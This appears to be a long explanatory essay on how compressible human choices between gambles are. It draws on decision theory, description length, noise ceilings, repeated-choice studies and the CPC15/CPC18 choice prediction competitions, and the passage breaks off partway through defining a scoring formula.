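# How compressible human preferences are: evidence from models that predict human choices

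## What does it mean to compress human preferences?

Human preferences are compressible to the extent that a short set of rules can reproduce people's choices. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues trace the search for such rules back almost 300 years. Much of the research concerns gambles, options that pay stated amounts of money with stated probabilities. Gambles are useful because a few numbers describe each one completely, so a researcher can write a candidate rule as a formula and measure how far its predictions are from people's actual choices.

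Peterson and colleagues add that good models of human decisions matter more as automated systems deal more closely with people. An AI system that learns what people want from their choices has an easier task if a short rule produces those choices. Some writers on AI doubt that such a rule exists. *Complexity of value*, an entry on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and AI, sets out the thesis that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, meaning that no short computer program could state them. The entry also acknowledges that simple rules can represent many human choices. Both could be true, since choices between gambles involve only a small and unusually tidy part of what people care about.

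### One choice problem

In *From Anomalies to Forecasts*, Erev, Ert and colleagues asked people to choose between 3 for sure and a gamble that pays 4 with probability 0.8 and nothing otherwise. The gamble's choice rate, meaning the share of choices that went to it, was 42%.

The share of people who choose the gamble varies between versions of the problem and can change with experience. In a 1979 version by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, with payoffs of 3,000 and 4,000, only 20% took the gamble. Erev and colleagues also had people face the small-stakes version repeatedly and see how their choices turned out. In the last five of 25 rounds, people chose the gamble 65% of the time.

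### From formulas to choice rates

The oldest rule is to take the option with the higher expected value, which weights each payoff x by its probability p:

EV = Σ pᵢxᵢ

The sure option is worth 3 and the gamble 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so anyone who followed this rule would always gamble.

In expected utility theory, people weight a subjective value of each payoff, u(x), by the same probabilities:

EU = Σ pᵢu(xᵢ)

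If each extra unit of money matters less than the one before, u flattens as x grows. For example, if u(x) = √x, the sure 3 has a utility of 1.73 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 2 = 1.60, so the preference switches to the sure 3.

In prospect theory people also distort the probabilities, and they judge payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point. For a simple gamble like this one,

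V = Σ w(pᵢ)v(xᵢ)

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, estimated both functions from the answers of 25 graduate students. At the median estimates, v(x) = x^0.88 for gains and v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses, so a loss weighs a little over twice as much as an equal gain. The weight on the probability of a gain is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61

A probability of 0.8 then counts as only 0.61, while certainty still counts as 1. The sure 3 is worth 2.63 and the gamble 0.61 × 3.39, or about 2.06. (For gambles with several outcomes, the 1992 version of the theory applies w to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount.)

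None of these formulas yields 42%. Each one ranks the two options, and a person who followed the ranking without error would choose the same way every time. Researchers therefore add a softmax choice rule, which turns a difference in value into a probability:

P(B) = e^(ηV(B)) / (e^(ηV(A)) + e^(ηV(B)))

The parameter η stands for consistency. At η = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and as η grows, the probability of choosing the better option approaches 1. Expected utility with the square-root curve gives 42% at η = 2.44, and prospect theory gives it at η = 0.56. Expected value cannot reach 42%, because it gives the gamble 50% at η = 0 and more than 50% at any positive η.

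### Held-out error

Two theories now fit the data perfectly, but this is weak evidence for either, since each had a free parameter and only one number to match. A better test is a problem not used in the fitting. Erev and colleagues also offered people a choice between 3 with probability 0.25 and 4 with probability 0.20, which divides both chances of winning in the original problem by four. This time 61% chose the 4. The table shows what each theory predicts for this second problem, using the values of η from the original.

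| Theory | η | Original problem (observed 42%) | Scaled-down problem (observed 61%) | Squared error on the scaled-down problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.012 |
| Expected utility, u(x) = √x | 2.44 | 42% | 48% | 0.017 |
| Prospect theory | 0.56 | 42% | 52% | 0.009 |

Expected utility fitted the original problem perfectly but did worse than a coin toss once both chances were quartered. No other utility curve could have predicted the switch people make, because quartering both chances also quarters both expected utilities (with u(0) set to zero), so the same option still has the higher expected utility. This switch is a form of the Allais paradox. Prospect theory allows for it because the weighting function w falls steeply just below certainty, but its prediction is still nine points too low.

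The last column shows the held-out error for a single problem. Serious tests average this error over many problems. Peterson and colleagues fitted models to about 9,000 choice problems, then computed the mean squared error (MSE) of the predicted choice rates on about 1,000 others.

Measuring error on held-out data guards against overfitting, which happens when a flexible model matches accidents of the sample. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives the example of a polynomial of degree n − 1 that passes exactly through n points but typically predicts new points from the same source badly. Overfitting is also a risk in research on choice. Erev and colleagues set out to explain 14 known departures from maximising expected value, and they warn that there are so many possible mechanisms that it is not hard to find a combination that fits all 14.

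### Description length

Prediction error does not show how simple a model is. For that, Grünwald's tutorial offers a two-part description length:

L(model) + L(data given model)

The first part is the number of bits needed to state the model. The second is the number needed to state the data to someone who already has the model. An outcome to which the model gives probability P takes −log₂ P bits, so more probable outcomes take fewer bits. The best model has the smallest total.

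Suppose 70% of people choose option A in some problem. Without a model, each choice costs one bit. A model that contains the true rate brings the cost of an A down to 0.51 bits and raises the cost of a B to 1.74. The average is

0.7 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.74 ≈ 0.88 bits per choice

So even perfect knowledge of the rate saves only 12%. Stating the rate as a whole percentage also takes about 6.7 bits, so 100 choices take about 95 bits in total instead of 100. For ten choices the total is 15.5 bits, more than the 10 bits needed to list them one by one. The model starts to save space at around 56 choices.

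Overconfidence also adds bits. A model that put the rate at 90% would need 1.10 bits per choice, more than the 1 bit needed without a model. Cueva (2026) gives the general result in *Theory as Data Compression*. The expected number of bits under any model is the entropy of the data (0.88 bits here) plus a penalty for the distance between the model's probabilities and the true ones.

The floor depends on the problem. At a rate of 42% it is 0.98 bits per choice, so the choices between 3 for sure and the gamble hardly compress at all. Erev and colleagues also offered a choice between winning 6 and winning 8 on the same event. After some experience, 98% of choices were for the 8, which puts the floor at 0.14 bits per choice.

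A short formula could therefore predict every choice rate exactly, with an MSE of zero, and still barely shorten a record of individual choices. So evidence that people's choice rates follow a simple law is often weak evidence that their individual choices are predictable.

### What keeps the description long

Noise lengthens the second part of the description. If a person would answer the same question differently tomorrow for no recordable reason, no addition to the model will help. Tversky and Kahneman had their students put a cash value on six of the gambles again in a later session. The correlation between a student's earlier and later values averaged only 0.55. Economists call the error that even the best possible model would make irreducible noise. They use completeness to mean the share of the achievable improvement that a given model attains.

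Interacting rules lengthen the first part. *How Many Mechanisms?* (Seror, 2026) uses a library of eight rules, each of which fits in a sentence. One rule is to take the option with the better worst case, which in the original problem is the sure 3. Another is to take the option with the better most likely payoff, which is the gamble. Together the rules can account for any choice, but naming one of eight equally likely rules takes three bits, while recording the choice itself takes one. The library therefore compresses choices only if a few rules account for most of them, or if the features of a problem can be used to predict which rule people will use. To test this, Seror measures how much more concentrated rule use is than standard models would produce.

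Context dependence changes which inputs a model needs. In all the formulas above, a gamble has the same value whatever it is compared with, so a list of values for 1,000 gambles has 1,000 entries. If each gamble's value depends on the alternative, the list may need an entry for each of the 499,500 pairs. A formula may be much shorter than that list, but it needs both gambles as inputs, and perhaps the wording and the setting as well.

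Unrecorded context looks like noise. In the original problem, the rate was 42% before feedback and 65% after it. Someone who pooled equal numbers of choices from the two settings would see a rate of 53.5% and a floor of 0.996 bits. Recording the setting lowers the average floor to 0.958 bits. The saving is small in this case, but it comes from predictable variation that would look random in the pooled data.

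### Populations and persons

Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, points out that a group can choose an option 60% of the time either because everyone picks it with probability 0.6 or because 60% of people always pick it and the others never do. If each person chooses only once, the data look the same in both cases. If 100 people each choose ten times, recording all 1,000 choices takes about 971 bits in the first case. In the second, it takes only about 97 bits, because it is enough to record whether each person always or never picks the option.

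Pooling choices across people can also make consistent individuals look inconsistent. In a snack experiment that Si reanalyses, 84% chose KitKat over M&M's, 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, and 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. If all three rates came from a single scale of value, the last should be the largest. But a population in which everyone always follows their own fixed ranking can produce exactly these figures. In Si's example, 58% rank KitKat first and Fruit Snacks last, 39% rank Fruit Snacks first, and 3% rank KitKat first and M&M's last.

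Conversely, noisy individuals can share a pattern. The repeated valuations of Tversky and Kahneman's 25 students agreed only loosely, but 22 of the students showed the same four tendencies. They tended to avoid risk when gains were likely or losses were unlikely, and to seek it when gains were unlikely or losses were likely.

A model that predicts a population's choices well may therefore not predict its individual members' choices as well. Peterson and colleagues fitted a model that blends several versions of the classic theories to everyone's choices, then adjusted it to each participant. On choices held out for each person, its average MSE was 0.058, a modest improvement over prospect theory's 0.063. Their main analysis covers almost 10,000 choice problems from the choices13k dataset, which mostly supports statements about groups. *A Random Rule Model* (2026), a companion to Seror's paper,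 explains that this is because the data combine many people's choices, so researchers cannot separate variation within a person from variation between people.

### Choices and the preferences behind them

Researchers have to infer preferences from choices, and the result depends on the theory they use. For example, the two models that fitted 42% exactly give different preferences for the same choices. Under expected utility with the square-root curve, winning 4 is worth 1.15 times as much as winning 3. Under prospect theory, it is worth 1.29 times as much.

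The method of asking also matters. People can choose between two gambles, or they can state the sure amount that each is worth to them. Since the early 1970s, experimenters have found that more people choose the safer gamble than value it more highly, and many concluded that stable preferences do not exist. In *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026) show that this gap can appear even if everyone's preferences are stable, provided that both kinds of answer are noisy and people differ from one another. They collected 747 experiments and found the gap in 70–80% of them. Even under their strictest assumptions, 80–90% of the experiments were consistent with stable preferences.

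But that test has little power. O'Donoghue and colleagues also analyzed data that linked both kinds of answer from the same person. Assuming normally distributed tastes and noise, they rejected stability in roughly 80% of 84 groups of data. In about half of the groups, people were more cautious when choosing, and in the other half they were more cautious when stating values. The linked data are the better evidence, though a rejection could also mean that the normality assumption is wrong. Either way, an inconsistent pair of answers does not by itself show that a person has no settled preference.

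### The problems and the language

Any estimate of compressibility is specific to the set of choice problems used to measure it. Peterson and colleagues found that people overweight unlikely events much less than in the classic studies, and they attributed this partly to using a wider range of problems.

A model's length also depends on the choice problems. Cueva compares expected utility with a theory in which people distort only the probabilities, giving each theory two free parameters. In a simulated experiment with 50 gambles, the complexity penalty, which grows with the range of data a model could fit, was about 2.7 bits for expected utility and 7.4 bits for the other theory. When Cueva narrowed the range of payoffs, the penalty for models with curved utility fell, because the curve could then have little effect on the choices. When expected utility generated the simulated choices, held-out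 prediction identified it as the right theory 68% of the time, compared with 99% for description length.

The length of a model's description also depends on the language it is written in. Grünwald explains that switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of the shortest description of any data by at most a fixed number of bits. That constant hardly matters for very long data, but it can decide which model is selected in the small samples typical of experiments. Length also depends on how precisely the parameters are stated. An exponent between 0 and 1 takes about 6.7 bits to two decimal places and 13.3 to four, and *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) notes that for models with many parameters, such as neural networks, the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts of the description. Counting symbols avoids the question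 of precision, but the count depends on which operations get their own symbol. *Decision-Making under Combinatorial Risk* (2026) counts 14 symbols for expected utility and 30 for prospect theory, but prospect theory would be shorter in a notation with a single symbol for the weighting function w.

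## How much of human choice can no model predict?

Even a perfect model of choice would make errors. When people chose between 3 for sure and an 80% chance of 4, 42% took the gamble. A researcher who knows nothing else about these people can do no better than predict a 42% chance of gambling for each of them, and that prediction is off for every individual choice. This remaining error is irreducible noise, and a model's error is hard to interpret without an estimate of this noise.

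### Completeness

Let y be 1 if a person takes the gamble and 0 otherwise. If the true rate is p and a model predicts q, the expected squared error is

E[(y − q)²] = p(1 − p) + (p − q)²

A better model can shrink only the second term. For the gamble above, the first term is 0.2436, while always predicting 50% gives an error of 0.25. The best possible model therefore reduces the error by only 0.0064.

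Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose judging a model by the share of the possible improvement that it achieves:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − irreducible error)

The naive error is the error of a simple benchmark, such as guessing at random. Completeness is 0 for a model that predicts no better than the benchmark and 1 for a model whose only remaining error is irreducible noise.

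One of their examples can be restated as a choice between gambles. Suppose a gamble can have two advantages over its alternative, a better best payoff and a better worst payoff, and that all four combinations are equally common. Everyone takes a gamble with both advantages and nobody takes one with neither. A simple model counts the advantages and predicts that 50% of people will take a gamble with exactly one. This is correct for population A. In population B, 10% take a gamble that has only the better best payoff, and 90% take one that has only the better worst payoff.

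| | Population A | Population B |
|---|---|---|
| Naive error (always predict 50%) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model error | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Irreducible error | 0.125 | 0.045 |
| Completeness | 100% | 61% |

The model's error is the same in both populations. Reducing it in A would require measuring something new, while in B a model that weights the two advantages separately would remove the remaining avoidable error.

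### Estimating the floor

When many people answer the same question, researchers can estimate irreducible noise without any theory. They build a lookup table of the average answer to each question in one part of the data and use it to predict the rest. Fudenberg and colleagues split their data into ten parts, predicted each part from the other nine and averaged the errors. A lookup table compresses nothing across questions and cannot predict answers to new ones. But with enough answers to each question, no model that uses the same features can predict more accurately than the table.

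They first applied this to 8,906 valuations of gambles by 179 students in Zurich. Each student gave the lowest sure payment they would prefer to each of 50 two-outcome gambles, half with gains and half with losses. Predicting the expected value gave a mean squared error of 103.81. Prospect theory with four free parameters reduced this to 68.43, so its predictions were still typically off by about eight units of money. But the lookup table's error was 65.58, so prospect theory was 92% complete.

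The lookup table's error slightly overstates the noise, because an average of n answers has sampling error too. This multiplies the expected error by 1 + 1/n, which adds less than 1% here. When Fudenberg and colleagues kept only a tenth of the data, or about 16 answers per average, the table's error rose to 69.47, which is higher than prospect theory's error on the full data. Models therefore look more complete than they are when there are too few answers per question.

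A lookup table is less reliable for datasets such as choices13k, which spread their choices over thousands of problems. Researchers can use a flexible machine-learning model instead, but it may miss some of the structure, so a completeness score measured against it is an upper bound.

### Valuations, coin flips and games

The table shows results for the valuations and two other tasks that Fudenberg and colleagues studied. The errors are mean squared errors for valuations and coin flips, and the share of wrong predictions for games.

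| Task | Naive error | Model error | Irreducible error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuing gambles | 103.81 | 68.43 | 65.58 | 92% |
| Imitating coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |
| Games where no move is always worse than another | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| Games where strategic reasoning forgoes a much larger joint payoff | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 68% |
| Games with one clearly best reply to random play | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |

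The 92% is good evidence that prospect theory describes average valuations of these 50 gambles well, but weaker evidence that the theory is true, because a formula with four parameters may be flexible enough to match most patterns people could have produced.

Some of the remaining noise comes from stable differences between people, which a single prediction for everyone misses but a few answers from each person can partly predict. Fudenberg and colleagues tested this by sorting people into three groups according to their valuations of five gambles, then predicting their valuations of the other 45. The estimated error floor fell to 55.45, roughly 15% lower than before, though the two floors come from different test sets and have sizeable standard errors. Prospect theory fitted separately to each group was 96% complete.

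In the coin-flip task, online workers tried to write strings of eight flips that a computer could not distinguish from real ones. After the researchers removed people who often repeated themselves, 471 people and 21,975 strings remained. The models predicted the eighth flip from the first seven. The better of two theories assumes that people expect flips to balance out, so a run of heads makes them more likely to write tails. Even the lookup table lowered the error by only 0.0059, and this theory lowered it by 0.0008, which makes its completeness about 14%. That estimate is fragile, because the theory's gain is about the size of its standard error, and completeness fell to 5% when the researchers used only each person's first 25 strings.

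The lookup table has 128 entries, one for each possible sequence of seven flips. A table with eight entries, one for each possible number of heads, achieved 59% of the possible improvement. So a table one-sixteenth the size captures most of the structure, and the theory misses much of that structure.

In each game, two players each choose one of three moves, and a grid shows the payoffs. The data contain 23,137 moves in 486 games, made by people who received no feedback. The model assumes that some players move at random, others choose the best reply to random play, and others reply to a mixture of less sophisticated players. Even a lookup table mispredicted 41% of moves in games where no move was always worse than another. It mispredicted only 27% in games where one move was clearly the best reply to random play, and there the model captured nearly everything that was predictable.

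### The sampling error of a choice rate

Many studies predict choice rates instead of individual choices. If everyone in a large population answered, the p(1 − p) term would disappear and a perfect model would have no error. In practice, n people answer, and the observed rate differs from the true one by chance. If their choices are independent, the variance of the observed rate is

p(1 − p)/n

This variance is also the mean squared error that a perfect model of choice rates would have. Its square root, the standard deviation, is the size of a typical error.

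| Answers (n) | MSE floor at p = 42% | Typical miss | MSE floor at p = 98% | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0244 | 15.6 points | 0.0020 | 4.4 points |
| 25 | 0.0097 | 9.9 points | 0.0008 | 2.8 points |
| 100 | 0.0024 | 4.9 points | 0.0002 | 1.4 points |
| 1,000 | 0.0002 | 1.6 points | 0.00002 | 0.4 points |

Prospect theory missed the 61% choice rate in Erev and colleagues' scaled-down problem by 9.3 points, a squared error of about 0.009. With only 26 independent answers, a perfect model would on average do no better, because the observed rate varies by chance from sample to sample.

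Repeated choices by one person carry less information than the same number of choices by different people. Suppose N people each answer a question m times, and ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same person. The variance becomes

p(1 − p)/(Nm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If 100 people each choose ten times, their 1,000 choices give as much information as 1,000 independent ones when ρ, the correlation between choices by the same person, is 0, but only as much as 182 when ρ = 0.5. When ρ = 1, everyone repeats their first answer, so the other nine add nothing. A researcher who ignores this correlation will underestimate the sampling error and may fault a good model for failing to predict random variation in the sample.

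The opposite mistake is to treat different people's choices as repeated choices by one person, which counts stable differences between people as noise. Neuroscientists face this problem when they estimate how well any model could predict brain recordings. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) shows that common methods can underestimate this limit, for instance when responses to the same stimulus differ systematically between subjects.

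### Asking the same person twice

Researchers measure the noise in each person's choices by asking the same person the same question more than once. *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data* (Hey and Orme, 1994) compared expected utility with rival theories using 100 choices between pairs of options, each asked on two separate occasions.

In *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) asked 103 students in Zurich to choose one gamble from each of 37 pairs, four times per pair and in random order. All but three students changed their choice on at least one pair, but in 81% of cases a student made the same choice all four times. The reported counts imply that two choices by the same student on the same pair differed about 10% of the time.

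This reversal rate can be used to estimate the noise that remains when a model accounts for both the person and the problem. Someone who chooses an option with probability π will give different answers on two independent occasions with probability 2π(1 − π), which is twice the irreducible squared error. The minimum expected squared error for these 37 pairs is therefore about 0.05, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

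By the same counts, students chose the gamble with the higher expected value 88% of the time. This very short rule therefore predicted a choice almost as well as the same student's answer on another occasion, which matched 90% of the time. The result depends heavily on which pairs of gambles were used, as many had a clearly better option.

People reverse their choices most often when they are nearly indifferent between the options. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues estimated each student's utility function from 20 other pairs, so the choices they were explaining did not shape the estimates. Across the 37 pairs, the correlation between consistency and the difference in expected utility between the two options was 0.71. Students were inconsistent about 50% of the time on pairs classed as hard, 16% on the 30 new pairs, and 1.5% on pairs classed as easy. The softmax choice rule builds in this pattern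 by making choices more random as the two options' values get closer.

The hard and easy pairs came from *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, in which Agranov and Ortoleva (2015) reached a different conclusion. They asked 80 students in Los Angeles the same ten questions three times each, with other questions in between. On each hard question, 39–51% of the students gave inconsistent answers, compared with at most 6% on any other question. They argued that differences in expected utility could not explain this gap, because those differences had little predictive power once the analysis included the hard and easy labels.

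Alós-Ferrer and colleagues have the stronger argument. The expected values differed by at least 15 tokens in every easy pair and by at most 7.25 in every hard pair. The easy and hard labels therefore already contained most of the information about distance, so a separate measure of distance could explain little more.

In a replication with different gambles, people switched only slightly more often on hard pairs than on easy ones. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, tested 109 students in Rome and found switching rates of 38% on hard pairs and 34% on easy ones. But they labeled pairs as hard or easy based on response times and disagreement in a pilot study, and one of the "easy" pairs had two gambles with the same expected value. They conclude that closeness in expected value does not matter, but in their later regressions, which account for conflicts between a gamble's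 attributes, people switched significantly less when expected values were further apart.

Even a good model of an individual can seem inaccurate when it is tested on few choices. Howlett and Paulus (2020), in *A parallel accumulator model accounts for decision randomness*, had 44 students choose 16 times from each of six pairs of gambles. Their model assumes that evidence for each option builds up at a speed that varies from trial to trial, and that the student picks the option whose evidence reaches a threshold first. They fitted it to half of each student's choices, and its predictions for the other half correlated at 0.45–0.67 with the actual choice rates. Each of those rates is based on only eight choices, so chance alone can move an observed rate about 18 points from a true rate of 50%.

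### Randomising on purpose

Some inconsistency may be deliberate. A person who is unsure how to value two gambles, and judges each option by its least favourable valuation, may prefer to choose between them at random. If gamble A is worth 10 and gamble B is worth 4 on one valuation, and the reverse on another, either gamble alone scores 4, but a 50:50 mix might be worth about 7 on both. Expected utility theory gives no reason to mix, because the mix has an expected utility halfway between those of the two gambles and so can never beat the better one.

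Agranov and Ortoleva tested this idea by asking students seven of their questions three times in a row, and told them about the repeats in advance. They reasoned that a person's mood or information would not change between consecutive repeats, so accidental switching should stop. But 71% of the students still switched at least once, compared with 90% when the repeats were far apart. Most of those who switched said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, often to hedge. Of all the students, 29% paid a small fee at least once to let a simulated coin decide. In the Rome replication, switching also persisted in consecutive repeats, at 27% on hard pairs and 20% on easy ones.

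The test is valid only if no new noise enters between consecutive repeats, and Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their data do not rule out models in which it does. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that people may weigh the options again each time, and that telling participants about the repeats may suggest that they should vary their answers.

Other studies test for mixing directly. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) reviews a study in which 53% of people handed a decision to a free coin flip. It also describes a German university application system in which students submitted several rankings at once and only one, drawn at random, counted. In that system, 14% of students submitted inconsistent rankings even when they had no strategic reason to. *Ranges of Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2023) found that most people mixed in most questions when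 they could choose the probability of each option.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues tested whether people answer a repeated question inconsistently because they want to mix their choices. After students had chosen four times between each pair of gambles, they could pick one of five urns for the pair, which gave the first gamble a 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% chance. They picked an urn that gave both gambles a chance in 945 cases, about a quarter of the total. The urn matched the proportions in the student's four earlier choices in only 15% of those cases.

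However, a perfect match is too strict a standard. Someone who wants a 50:50 mix and picks between the two options at random with equal odds will split four choices evenly only 37.5% of the time. For the mixes these students chose, independent randomising would produce a match in about 40% of cases, still far more than the observed 15%. In 61% of the cases where students chose a mix, they had earlier taken the same gamble all four times.

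In a later experiment with 221 people, participants chose a costly coin flip only 4.5% of the times it was offered. About a quarter of them chose it at least once, close to the 29% that Agranov and Ortoleva found. So some people do randomise on purpose, but when the same question is repeated at scattered points, most of the inconsistency looks like ordinary noise from people who are nearly indifferent between the options. The individual choices of people who randomise on purpose are no easier to predict, but the mix they prefer may be stable and simple to describe.

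### The Horizon Task

Randomness can also be useful when people are still learning about their options. In the Horizon Task, a person chooses between two slot machines whose average payouts are unknown. Each game starts with four instructed plays, followed by either one free choice or six. With six choices left, trying the machine that looks worse can be worthwhile, because what the person learns can improve later choices. People's first free choices are more variable in games with six free choices than in games with one.

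Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Random Exploration is Random* whether this extra variability contains structure that simple models miss. They combined about 1.27 million trials from 1,392 people. In more than half of these trials, people were told which option to choose. The main analyses predict only the first free choice in each of 169,376 games.

The baseline model had three parameters: the value of information, a preference for the left or right machine, and noise. It scored 0.217 on McFadden's pseudo-R², the proportion by which a model reduces the prediction loss of a constant guess, while seven neural networks scored 0.312–0.385. Encoding the choices takes about 0.78 bits per choice with the baseline and 0.61 with the best network, not counting the bits needed to state the models. The lowest-scoring network had only two hidden units in its recurrent layer, yet it achieved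 more than half of the best network's gain over the baseline.

The networks captured structure that the baseline missed, but long-horizon choices were still harder to predict. The table shows the share of choices that the models predicted correctly.

| Analysis | Baseline, short horizon | Baseline, long horizon | Networks, short horizon | Networks, long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pooled | 80.7% | 73.2% | 81.1% | 73.1% |
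| Adjusted to each person | 79.9% | 73.7% | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| First game only | 88.1% | 76.7% | 82.8% | 75.3% |
| With earlier games as input | – | – | 78.4% | 73.0% |

The networks' accuracy gap between short-horizon and long-horizon choices ranges from 5.4 to 8.0 percentage points. The gap narrowed in the first-game analysis because the networks' short-horizon accuracy fell more than their long-horizon accuracy. They did worse than the baseline at both horizons, so the narrowing is poor evidence for Luo and colleagues' suggestion that the networks recovered some structure in long-horizon choices. The networks adjusted to each person are better evidence, since they gained about two points at both horizons.

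Luo and colleagues conclude in their abstract that random exploration "truly is substantially random", but this goes further than their results allow. The networks could use only the recorded choices, rewards, task conditions and identities. In their discussion, they acknowledge that gaze, fidgeting, attention, arousal or boredom could also influence choices systematically. For example, if people's attention wandered more in long games, the effect would appear as noise in a model that had no measure of attention.

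A gap in accuracy can also arise without extra noise. A long horizon makes the less familiar machine more attractive, which can leave people closer to indifferent between the two and make their choices harder to predict. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the baseline's noise parameter still rose with the horizon in games where people had seen each machine twice and neither offered more information.

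A more flexible formula using the same inputs probably would not close the gap, since several kinds of network failed to do so. The results don't show whether the gap comes from true randomness or a missing feature. Luo and colleagues propose adding eye tracking, video, pupil size and heart rate to the task. If those measurements closed the gap, the missing-feature explanation would be right. Otherwise, the case for true randomness would be stronger, though there could be some other unmeasured cause.

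## What did the choice prediction competitions show?

A researcher who compares theories of choice usually picks the problems, the rival theories and the fitting method, and can adjust all of them after seeing the data. Choice prediction competitions remove much of that freedom. The organisers define a space of choice problems and publish how people chose in a sample of them. Teams build models from these data. The organisers also run an experiment on new problems from the same space, and the model that predicts those choices with the lowest error wins. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026), in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers’ Expectations*, add that nobody judges the assumptions behind an entry, so teams can try ideas that journal reviewers might resist.

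### CPC15 and CPC18

In 2015, Erev and colleagues ran CPC15, the first of two competitions to predict choices between gambles. It had 150 problems, 90 for building models and 60 for testing them. The problems included demonstrations of 14 well-known anomalies, such as the Allais paradox, loss aversion and people's dislike of unknown probabilities. One problem was a choice between 3 for sure and an 80% chance of 4.

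*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes the second competition, CPC18, which covered a wider range of problems. Teams could train their models on the 150 problems from CPC15 and 60 new ones, and had to predict choices on another 60. The full dataset holds 694,500 choices by 926 people. Of these people, 446 took part in the CPC15 experiments and 480, mostly students in Israel, took part in two new ones.

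Each person faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each. The first five rounds gave no feedback. From the sixth round on, people saw what both options had paid. At the end they received the payoff from one randomly selected choice. An option could have up to ten outcomes. In about a fifth of the new problems, one option was ambiguous, meaning that people saw its payoffs but not their probabilities. For each problem, a model had to predict five choice rates, one for each block of five rounds.

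Teams had to submit working code by 24 July 2018. The organisers published the test problems a day later, so nobody could tune a model to them. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 models in time. Registrants who answered a survey afterwards had spent an average of 66 hours on the task.

### How BEAST makes a choice

In both competitions the organisers gave entrants a version of BEAST as a baseline to beat. BEAST simulates many people, each of whom compares the two options in three steps:

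1. The simulated person makes a best estimate of each option's expected value. If the problem states the probabilities, this is simply the expected value. For an ambiguous option it is a pessimistic guess, which moves towards the true value as feedback comes in.
2. The person imagines between one and three outcomes of each option and averages them. Each imagined outcome comes from one of four sampling tools, described below.
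3. Random noise enters the comparison. There is less of it when one option stochastically dominates the other, which means that it offers at least as good a chance of reaching any given payoff.

With S for the average imagined payoff and e for the noise, the person chooses B over A if

(EV_B − EV_A) + (S_B − S_A) + e > 0

According to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, the simulation uses 4,000 such people, each with their own values for six properties. The model's parameters are the upper limits of those properties, and Seror lists the limits that Erev and colleagues fitted.

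| Parameter | Fitted limit | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| σ | 7 | Size of the noise |
| κ | 3 | Number of imagined outcomes |
| β | 2.6 | Initial tendency to use biased sampling tools |
| γ | 0.5 | How readily the person turns pessimistic |
| θ | 1.8 | How fast feedback reduces the bias |
| φ | 0.07 | Pessimism about ambiguous options |

A person's κ is 1, 2 or 3, with equal chances. The other properties can take any value between 0 and the limit.

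The choice between 3 for sure (A) and an 80% chance of 4 (B) shows how the steps fit together. Take a simulated person in the middle of every range, with κ = 2, σ = 3.5, β = 1.3 and θ = 0.9. One of the four sampling tools is unbiased and the other three are biased. After t rounds of feedback, the chance that an imagined outcome comes from a biased tool is

β / (β + 1 + t^θ)

Before any feedback, the chance of using a biased tool is 1.3/2.3, or 57%, so each of the three biased tools has a 19% chance and the unbiased one has 43%. The table shows the gamble's advantage over the sure 3 under each tool.

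| Tool | What the person imagines | Gamble's lead | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased | Outcomes at their stated probabilities | +1 (80%) or −3 (20%) | +0.2 |
| Equal weighting | All possible outcomes equally likely | +1 (50%) or −3 (50%) | −1.0 |
| Contingent pessimism | The worst outcome of each option | −3 | −3.0 |
| Sign | Any gain counts as 4, the range of payoffs in the problem | 0 (80%) or −4 (20%) | −0.8 |

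Suppose the first imagined outcome comes from the unbiased tool, which produces a 4, and the second from contingent pessimism. The gamble's leads are +1 and −3, which average −1. The gamble's expected value is 0.2 higher, so the total before noise is −0.8. This person gambles only if the noise exceeds 0.8, which happens 41% of the time. Averaging over all possible pairs of draws gives a predicted gambling rate of 44%, close to the 42% that Erev and colleagues observed.

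In the last five rounds, this one simulated person has seen about 17 rounds of feedback, and only 9% of draws come from biased tools. The unbiased draws usually favour the gamble because it pays more than 3 in 80% of rounds. The simulated person's rate of choosing the gamble therefore rises to 53%, but the real rate rose further, to 65%.

Erev and colleagues stress that BEAST does not use subjective weighting functions. In their account, feedback makes people more sensitive to the probability of regret, the chance that the option they turned down pays more. A person who imagines only one or two outcomes will tend to pick the option that usually pays more, even if the other has a higher expected value.

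### The results of CPC18

The organisers scored entries by MSE and also converted the scores into an equivalent number of observations (ENO). This is the number of people whose average behaviour predicts the next person's behaviour as well as the model does. The average of n people has an expected squared error of s²/n, where s² is the variance between people. Setting this equal to the model's own squared error and solving for n gives

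ENO = s² / (MSE − s²/N)

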